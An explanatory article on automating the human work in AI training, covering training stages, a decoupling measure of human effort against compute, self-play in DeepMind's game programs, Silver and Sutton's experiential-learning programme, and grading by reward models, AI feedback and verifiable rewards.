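# Removing human bottlenecks from AI training: automated data, feedback and research

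## What would it mean to remove humans from the improvement loop?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the model, developers run it on data, score its output, and adjust the weights to improve the score. This requires people as well as a great deal of computing hardware ("compute"). People wrote the text the model first learns from. Others write example answers, compare the model's attempts, devise problems and tests to mark the answers, and decide what to change in the next model.

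Developers can buy more compute fairly easily, but skilled human work is expensive and harder to scale. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which cites Bloomberg. Developers therefore have good reason to automate human jobs wherever they can. These jobs occur throughout the improvement loop, the repeated cycle of producing data and tasks, training a model, testing it and changing the method, and some are much easier to automate than others.

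### What people supply at each stage

Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective in its standard form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is a document from the collection D, x_t is its t-th token, and P_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that token, given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts θ to increase the sum. People supply the text, but nobody has to mark the model's predictions, because each document already contains the correct next token.

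The amounts are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, also released the data, code and training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. Two shorter rounds of training follow. One uses 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the other teaches the model to handle long documents.

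Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. It treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts it, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by continuing the same next-token training on a small set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the example of about 0.6 billion tokens of dialogue against 4 trillion in pretraining, or about one token for every 6,700. People still supply demonstrations for this stage, but no longer all of them. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's reasoning model includes synthetic examples (text that a model or program produced) with long worked solutions.

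The next stage is learning from preferences. People rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization, a variant that needs less compute, drops the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the ranked pairs. People supply the taste in both methods. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these later stages, preference training is good at shaping a model's taste but poor at making its answers correct, and developers often skip it when a program can check the answers.

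In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task and training shifts its weights towards whatever earned reward. The reward need not come from people's preferences. The developers of Mellum 2, another recent family of models, used only prompts whose answers a program could check. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward, and no person grades the individual answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers did this to avoid needing a reward model, whose errors might have swamped the training signal.

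People are still needed at this stage to supply the tasks and the means of checking them. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a developer that wants a model to make better slide decks buys a working clone of PowerPoint from a data vendor for the model to practise in. The purchase also includes a grading rubric, which the vendor may hire management consultants and designers to write. The package combines an environment, meaning a setting in which a model acts, with tasks and a way of scoring them. For programming, vendors buy companies' code repositories, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes. The model receives the code as it stood before a fix and has to find the repair. Contractors also do a lot of piecework, writing prompts, assessing a model's reasoning and grading its outputs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports on this work from the contractors' side.

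The order of the training stages matters because each depends on earlier human input. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that was supposed to learn to use a search tool by RL alone. Before any fine-tuning, its search queries were malformed and every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat and there were no successes to reinforce. Ettinger and colleagues did train one variant of Olmo 3 by RL directly from the base model, but they had deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of the base model's training, so it had already been trained on demonstrations.

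### The training loop and the research loop

Evaluation is the last step of each round. Developers run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and use the scores to decide what to do next. This step still involves manual work. To group its benchmarks by the ability they measure, the Olmo team ran a clustering algorithm over 23,000 scores from 70 models, then chose the cut-off by hand and moved a few tasks between groups.

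Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of their reasoning model, which has 32 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors. Pretraining and its follow-up rounds took about 47 of those days. The 56 days don't include the team's earlier research, which worked out the training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. For the later stages, where theory gives little guidance, the team ran each step several times with different settings and kept the best result.

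The improvement loop contains two loops: the training loop, which changes one model's weights using data, tasks and feedback, and the research loop, which changes the training method itself from one model to the next. Olmo 3 offers an example of each. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors, about 113,000 processor-hours, and got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. That gain came from the training loop, with more compute and essentially the same method. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 80.6 percent on AIME 2024, a set of American competition mathematics problems, up from 4.6 percent for its predecessor Olmo 2 at the same parameter count. Most of that increase must come from the research loop, which brought new data, new training stages, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers (and so uses far more compute on each question).

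Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, makes the same distinction more formally. He treats a model as the result of applying a learning algorithm to a training signal, both of which people provide today. A self-improving system would have to generate its own training signal and gain more from it than existing human signals provide. It would also have to choose its own learning algorithm and keep acquiring knowledge after pretraining without losing what it already knew. The signal condition concerns the training loop and the algorithm condition the research loop, and a system could meet either one alone.

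Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, points out in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that programs have refined their own performance in response to feedback for decades. He considers it much harder to build a system that can do the research needed for a more powerful successor. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system creating a better one that "in turn designs and creates an even better one". This is a claim about the research loop. Whether it would make progress accelerate is a separate question, discussed later.

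### Decoupling

Humans can be removed from the improvement loop partly or completely, and from some stages but not others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a self-improvement cycle can involve AI agents, people and automated evaluators together, so anyone who calls it autonomous has to specify how much human involvement remains and where.

A usable definition starts from two kinds of human input. Initial human input is work that people supply once, such as an existing body of text or the rules of a game. Recurring human input is work that must grow as training grows, such as grading each new answer. Capability gains decouple from human effort when more compute yields better models without a proportional rise in recurring human input. In symbols, suppose that a developer who uses an amount of compute C productively needs H hours of recurring human work, and that

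$$H \propto C^{\alpha}$$

If α is 1, doubling the compute means doubling the human hours, and the two are fully coupled. If α is 0, the extra compute needs no extra human hours. A developer that needs 10 percent more human hours for each doubling of compute has an α of about 0.14. Because the compute must be used productively, a developer that doubles its compute without hiring anyone has not decoupled the two if its model gets no better.

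This is a much weaker condition than using no human input at all. A system could start from every book ever written and still meet it, as long as further gains did not require new books. Even AlphaZero, the game-playing program usually cited as learning without human examples, started with rules that people wrote.

Suppose an expert can produce 100 training tasks an hour. A million tasks would then take 10,000 expert hours, and 100 million would take a million hours. If experts instead spent 10,000 hours building a program that generates tasks, those hours would be enough for either number, provided the tasks stayed useful. At $120 an hour, the top rate advertised for software engineers in the Bloomberg report, 100 million tasks would cost $120 million by hand and $1.2 million with the program, excluding compute.

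The proviso carries a lot of weight. Say the generator drifts, and experts must spend 1,000 hours repairing it for every 10 million tasks it produces:

| Number of tasks | Expert hours, by hand | Expert hours, generator without repairs | Expert hours, generator with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 billion | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,010,000 |

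With repairs, the generator still needs only about a hundredth of the human work of making tasks by hand at the largest scale. But between the last two rows, human work rises fifty-fold for a hundred-fold rise in tasks, and beyond that it grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks. The generator has reduced the human work per task, but the total still depends on how many tasks are made. A developer with a fixed budget might not care about this distinction. For anyone who wants to know whether progress could continue with a fixed number of people, the main thing to find out is whether total human work must keep growing with the number of tasks.

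Environments will probably need upkeep. ChinaTalk reports that they lose value as models improve, and that a good one needs tasks whose difficulty suits a particular model. A model learns little from a task it solves on every attempt or on none. An environment looks like initial input because a vendor can sell it to another customer at almost no extra cost, but the input recurs if people must build each replacement.

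Brendan Foody, founder of the data company Mercor, claims that demand for specialised human knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, in a statement carried by PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Foody sells that knowledge, and investors had just valued his company at $20 billion, so his forecast warrants some scepticism. Developers' spending on human input is evidence that they still find it worth buying, but it doesn't show how much they would need if they had better substitutes.

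### The Bitter Lesson

Much of the confidence that substitutes for humans will arrive goes back to a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to assume that the available computing power is fixed, so they try to improve programs by building in what people know about the problem. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

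Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course some 20 years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with few built-in assumptions displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he urges researchers to build in only methods that let systems make discoveries, rather than what people have already discovered.

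Sutton's essay is suggestive evidence for decoupling, but more limited than its admirers often assume. He chose prominent successes, so the essay doesn't show how often adding computation failed. More importantly, he criticizes relying on knowledge that researchers write into the program, which is different from learning from human data. He credits modern speech recognition partly to "learning on huge training sets", and those sets contain human speech. A language model pretrained on trillions of tokens of human writing follows his advice about method but still depends on people for nearly all its training data. Whether computation can replace that data too is a separate question, and chess is a weak guide to the answer because a program can determine who won from the rules alone.

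The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, a commentator's essay, extends the lesson to AI research itself. One reason for caution is that testing a new idea about pretraining may require a training run, whereas a chess program can play a vast number of games using little compute for each. The Olmo team saved compute by trying ideas on small models, but had to design special metrics because small models often score no better than chance on the benchmarks that matter.

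### Quantity, quality and coverage

The human contribution that computation would have to replace also depends on which kind of data is missing. Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides data shortages into three types, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley.

A developer has a shortage of quantity when it needs more of what it already has, such as more programming environments of the same difficulty. The invented task generator addresses this kind of shortage.

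A shortage of quality means that the existing data covers the right skill, but at too low a standard. Developers might fix this by adding expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems, or by filtering out the worst material. Forethought argues that past improvements have mostly moved data up towards a "human-quality ceiling", the best that developers can readily extract from experts and from things that experts built. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. To get above the ceiling, developers or their models have to construct better data themselves. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because it is easier to set a difficult problem and verify the answer than to solve it. That seems right for mathematics and code, but is much less clear for a legal brief or a choice of research direction.

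A shortage of coverage means the data lacks some knowledge or skill altogether. Forethought's example is a dataset of finished Excel models that contains no record of anyone building one. More compute can produce more finished spreadsheets, but the missing steps have to come from an expert who records them or a model that works them out by trial and error, with a reliable way to check its attempts.

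## What did game-playing systems learn without human examples?

Board games provide the clearest example of a training loop that runs without recurring human input. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each program needed less human input than the one before.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control the larger area. The game has far too many possible continuations to search in full, so a program needs to judge which moves to consider and who is ahead. The original AlphaGo used two neural networks for this. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved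 through reinforcement learning. Its value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. That version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger one, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

These early versions started from thousands of human games, according to Google DeepMind (2017), but AlphaGo Zero used none. Its network began with random weights, so it played random moves in its first games. It received only the recent history of stones on the board, without the hand-designed features that earlier Go programs used to describe a position.

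### How AlphaGo Zero trains

The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. Before training, neither is useful. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search improves on the network's estimates by exploring moves that could follow.

The search builds a tree of positions with a branch for each move. Before every move in the actual game it repeats the same routine 1,600 times. It starts from the current position and works down the tree, at each step choosing the move a that maximises

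$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the move has led to, and P(s,a) is the network's original probability for it. The constant c_puct controls how much the search explores. A move with a high probability but few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as visits increase, so the search gradually concentrates on moves with high average values. When the search reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages of all the moves that led there.

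The final visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, π. Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent. If the search spends 320 of its 1,600 visits on the first move, 1,120 on the second and 160 on the third, the new probabilities are 20, 70 and 10 percent. Moves chosen using the new probabilities are usually much stronger than those the network would choose alone, because the search looks several moves ahead.

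The program plays both sides of a game in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Each position then receives a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network gave v = 0.1 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In the example it comes to 1.14, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's 20, 70 and 10 percent. The third term, whose multiplier c is only 0.0001, penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

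The updated network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better probabilities for it to learn from. Although the program learns from its own output, its mistakes get corrected because the rules of the game determine who wins. If the network overrates some kind of position, it will keep losing from that position, and training will lower its estimate. As a further safeguard, each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and took over producing the training games only if it won more than 55 percent of them.

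### What the self-taught program achieved

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and at 72 hours beat it by 100 games to 0, running on four of Google's specialised processors (TPUs) to its opponent's 48. Silver and colleagues report that the program rediscovered much of what human players know, including standard corner sequences, and later tended to play variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn "ladders", which are long capturing sequences, early on, but the program learned them only late in training.

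To compare self-play with learning from people, the team trained an identical network to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

That result shows a limit to imitation, but it doesn't show that starting from human data caps what a program can later learn. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, so its human start did not confine it to human level. A second, larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but the two programs differed in their features and search as well as their starting points, so the match doesn't show how much the human games held Master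 back.

The larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games, about six times as many as the first run, and nobody had to play, annotate or grade any of them. In the notation introduced earlier, α was roughly 0 for this part of the work. People did make a single decision to double the network from 20 blocks to 40. The games required a lot of computation. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so one machine would have needed about 12 years to play even the first run's 4.9 million games.

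### AlphaZero drops the tuning for Go, and MuZero the simulator

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so the team turned each position into eight training examples. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed this step, which would fail in chess because pawns move only forward. They also stopped tuning the search for each game, apart from scaling the random noise that encourages exploration. Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm.

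| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
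| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero's first run |

AlphaZero's training times look short because 5,000 TPUs generated games in parallel. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that people had refined by hand over many years. They relied on speed. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand.

The chess match drew criticism. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on the result, notes that Stockfish had to spend a fixed minute on every move, however obvious, and played without its usual opening library and tables of perfect endgame play. It also puts the margin at only about 100 points on the Elo rating scale, where a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 75 percent. This criticism concerns how much better AlphaZero was, but even a narrow win over a weakened Stockfish would have required extremely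 strong chess, which AlphaZero had learned without seeing a human game.

The algorithm was general, but the team trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero's search also needed a simulator to compute the exact position each move would produce, which programmers supplied by coding the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the simulator with a learned model. One part of MuZero's network turns observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A second part takes this state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part predicts move probabilities and a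 value, as in AlphaZero. The network is trained only to predict the search's choices, the rewards and the final result, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method was unsuitable, and outscored the previous best system on 42 of them. Its designers describe it as having no knowledge of the rules, which is true only of its planning. To learn how a game worked, MuZero had to play a working version of it, which carried out every move, supplied the legal moves in the current position, and determined who had won.

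### What people still supplied

People still wrote the rules or built the game, defined what counted as winning, designed the network and the search, and chose which game to learn. Defining a win in Go took some thought, because the scoring rules people use only work once players have settled their boundaries. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with a different scoring system that works on any final position.

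The network's design strongly affected how well it played. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead is expected to score about 97 percent against its opponent. Self-play adjusts a network's weights but not its design, so these gains came from the research loop.

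Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes DeepMind's claim that its programs started as a blank slate. He treats cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero and a close to it. The Go programs came with tree search, the rules, and convolutional layers, a network structure that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board. DeepMind's team also knew Go well and included Fan Hui. Marcus concludes that the programs show how much can be gained by building in the right things. As part of his case, he supposes that DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had less built in, would have failed at Go, but he has no test to support this.

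MuZero, which appeared almost two years later, showed that one item on Marcus's list was unnecessary, because it played no worse without coded rules in its search. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its tree search with a standard trial-and-error method on the game Ms. Pac-Man, the system learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The designers also relied on human knowledge in small ways. For chess, they gave MuZero the last 100 board positions instead of 8, because it could not otherwise predict draws correctly.

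Marcus is right that these systems contained human knowledge, but their designers supplied nearly all of it before training began. They built in search and convolution once, and a run of 29 million games needed no more of either than a run of 4.9 million. His objection therefore counts against the phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper, but not against the claim that training could grow without more human input. The objection is stronger when the task changes. Marcus notes that people can adapt to a board of a different size or answer questions about a position, whereas these programs would have to retrain for a new board size and could not answer questions at all.

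### Why two-player games suit self-play

The rules of a two-player game such as Go determine the winner automatically and without error, however strong the players become. In most work that people care about, results get harder to judge as the work gets better. For example, it may take a good lawyer to judge a legal brief.

A computer can also simulate a Go move in a tiny fraction of a second, and a bad move does no harm. AlphaGo Zero could therefore start with random moves and make millions of poor ones as it learned.

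The third advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay suitably difficult without anyone having to write harder exercises. If a player wins with probability q, the variance of the result is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 when the player wins 99 percent of the time. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or a champion, so the results stay informative throughout training. A language model has no such opponent by default, so researchers who apply self-play to language have to find a substitute.

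Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which both players see the whole position and one player's gain is the other's loss. StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, is less suited to the approach because each player sees only part of the map and a game takes thousands of small actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, but it first learned to imitate replays of human games instead of starting from random play. It then improved by playing against versions of itself.

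AlphaStar had automatic scoring, a fast simulator and opponents that improved, but these advantages are apparently not always enough to make learning from scratch practical. A player that makes random choices in StarCraft will rarely carry out anything like a plan, so training has little to reinforce. The language model described earlier, which could not learn to use a search tool by RL alone, had the same problem. Learning from human replays made AlphaStar good enough that trial and error could start to work.

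### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led much of this work at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, turned the lessons from games into a general programme for AI. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Imitation can reproduce many human abilities, they say, but new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing human data. They want data that improves as the agent does, and they expect the output of any fixed data generator to become too easy for the agent.

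Their leading example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker. AlphaProof is a strong example of decoupling, but it is also another system that began with human work.

The essay gives experiential agents four features. They would learn from long streams of experience over months or years, whereas today's chatbots carry little from one conversation to the next. They would act on and observe the world directly, for instance by operating a computer or a telescope, as well as through dialogue. Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning they would come from the consequences of an action rather than from an expert's prior judgment of it. They would plan and reason about their experience in ways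 that need not copy human thought, perhaps using an internal model to predict the results of each action.

The argument depends mostly on the third feature. If an expert rates a proposed cake recipe only by reading it, the agent can never learn that a recipe the expert dislikes is delicious. It could learn this if someone baked the cake and reported how it tasted. Silver and Sutton say that relying on prejudgement usually limits performance, and that grounded signals such as exam results, energy use or the strength of a material would remove that limit. They add that users' feedback could guide which signals an agent pursues.

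A grounded reward can still require human work. If someone has to taste a cake for every new recipe the agent tries, the human input recurs just as it does when people grade answers. An agent that learns from energy meters or materials tests avoids this, but may still have to wait for results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that trials of a new drug can't be finished overnight, and they suggest that such delays might slow AI self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and most real-world experiments will never come close to that rate.

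Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing methods stalled because games are closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and agents trained on them did not progress to open-ended problems where the goal is hard to specify. Language models took over because human text covers an enormous range of tasks. Silver and Sutton predict that computer-using agents, together with RL on reasoning, will now bring the older approach back with the breadth it lacked. Their best evidence still comes from games and formal mathematics, where checking is automatic, and they give no figures for their claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing".

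### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest-ever seed round, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes agents that would use internal simulations to predict the results of their actions and keep adapting for months or years.

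Ineffable departs from current practice by not pretraining on human data. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge without large human datasets, with AlphaZero as the project's main model. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that gave the field a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. In September the company hired three of his former colleagues from AlphaStar, where self-play began with human examples.

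Sutton left Keen Technologies, another AI company, in July and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The main account of their plans is Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the page for a podcast interview. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a dim light bulb. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, has a financial interest in this line of research because it led Ineffable's funding round, and one of its interviewers told Sutton that his essay was the bible of the field. Its page therefore shows what the founders intend but is poor evidence that they will succeed.

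Their approach builds on a design called OaK, which Sutton presented in 2025. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) explains that every part of the system learns continually, that the system learns a separate learning rate for each weight, and that the agent keeps forming new abstractions from its experience. The reason for learning continually is what Javed calls the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) explains that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. Its approximations will always be wrong somewhere and will need updating as its circumstances change.

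Neither company appears to have published experimental results yet. Oak Lab is only a few months old. Ineffable has had more time and far more money, but Exame noted in April that it had no established product, and Kahn reports that in September the company confirmed its new hires but declined to comment further. Ineffable's valuation reflects Silver's record and investors' hopes, and is very weak evidence about whether an agent can acquire general knowledge without human text.

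Sutton also considers it a big mistake to make up for a shortage of human data with synthetic data, as most of the industry has chosen to do. His reasons, reported in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…*, are that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" compared with the real one.

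AlphaGo Zero succeeded despite Sutton's objection, but it had an exact simulator, because the rules of Go are the whole of the game. A program generated all 29 million of its training games, so its data was synthetic. Go also fits the big world hypothesis fairly well, because it has vastly more positions than any network could store, yet a program with fixed weights plays it at a superhuman level. A simulated customer or chemical reaction is an approximation, and an agent that trains on it long enough may learn its errors. MuZero provides a small hint of this problem. In Go, its learned model was good enough that longer searches kept improving its play, even at a hundred times the length used in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate there. Sutton's objection is therefore strongest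 where a simulator has to stand in for people or the physical world, and much weaker for code and formal mathematics, where a computer can run the real thing.

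## How can a model's answers be graded without people?

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt a model makes. The rules of Go determine who won, but no such rule determines whether an answer in ordinary language is good. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model for 10,400 steps, using 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A person who spent one minute grading each answer would need about 89,000 hours.

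### Reward models and AI feedback

RLHF cuts this work because people compare only a sample of answers, and the reward model grades the rest. The usual way to fit a reward model to the comparisons comes from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

where R(a) is the score the reward model gives to answer a. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

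People supply the comparisons at the start, and one fixed set produces a reward model that can grade any number of answers. But the reward model learned from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote, so its scores become less trustworthy as RL moves the language model towards kinds of answers that nobody compared. Developers can collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers. People then have to do more work, but far less often than if they graded every answer.

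With AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of people. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a short list of principles in plain language, such as choosing the less harmful response. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads two answers along with a principle and picks the better one, and these choices train the reward model. The original experiments used AI feedback only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. For the harmlessness comparisons, the initial human input shrinks to the principles and whatever the judging model had already learned from people.

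DeepSeek later used AI feedback for helpfulness too. Guo and colleagues showed an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, a user's question with two candidate answers and asked which was better. They asked four times per pair and shuffled the order of the answers, since a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. They kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winners and losers so the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers. This left 66,000 pairs. The longer preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes the judge's instructions, which tell it to write its own answer first and then assess the candidates for helpfulness, relevance and concision.

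### Exact answers and unit tests

A verifiable reward is a score that a program assigns by checking the model's answer, without a judge's opinion. For mathematics problems, the model puts its final answer in a specified place and the program compares it with a reference answer. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek's training data for reasoning included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all of which a program could mark.

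An answer key is initial input for its own question, since people write it once and developers can then use it to grade any number of attempts. But each new question needs its own key, so the human work still grows with the number of questions unless developers can also automate the writing of tasks, which the next section covers.

DeepSeek automated part of the work of writing tests. It collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that do not publish their test cases, and had a model write programs to generate candidate tests. It then ran the tests on solutions that people had submitted to those sites. It discarded any test that a correct submission failed, and favoured tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. People had already written the submissions, so checking the tests required no new human grading.

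An exact check of the final answer gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. On a question with four options, a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them. It also did little RL on software engineering tasks because evaluating them took so long, and its final model improved only modestly in that area.

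### Group-relative policy optimisation

An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model according to the answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. A right answer to a question the model always gets right should therefore change the model very little. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. That network is usually about as large as the language model, and the prediction is hard because a long chain of reasoning may later reverse its early conclusions.

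Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

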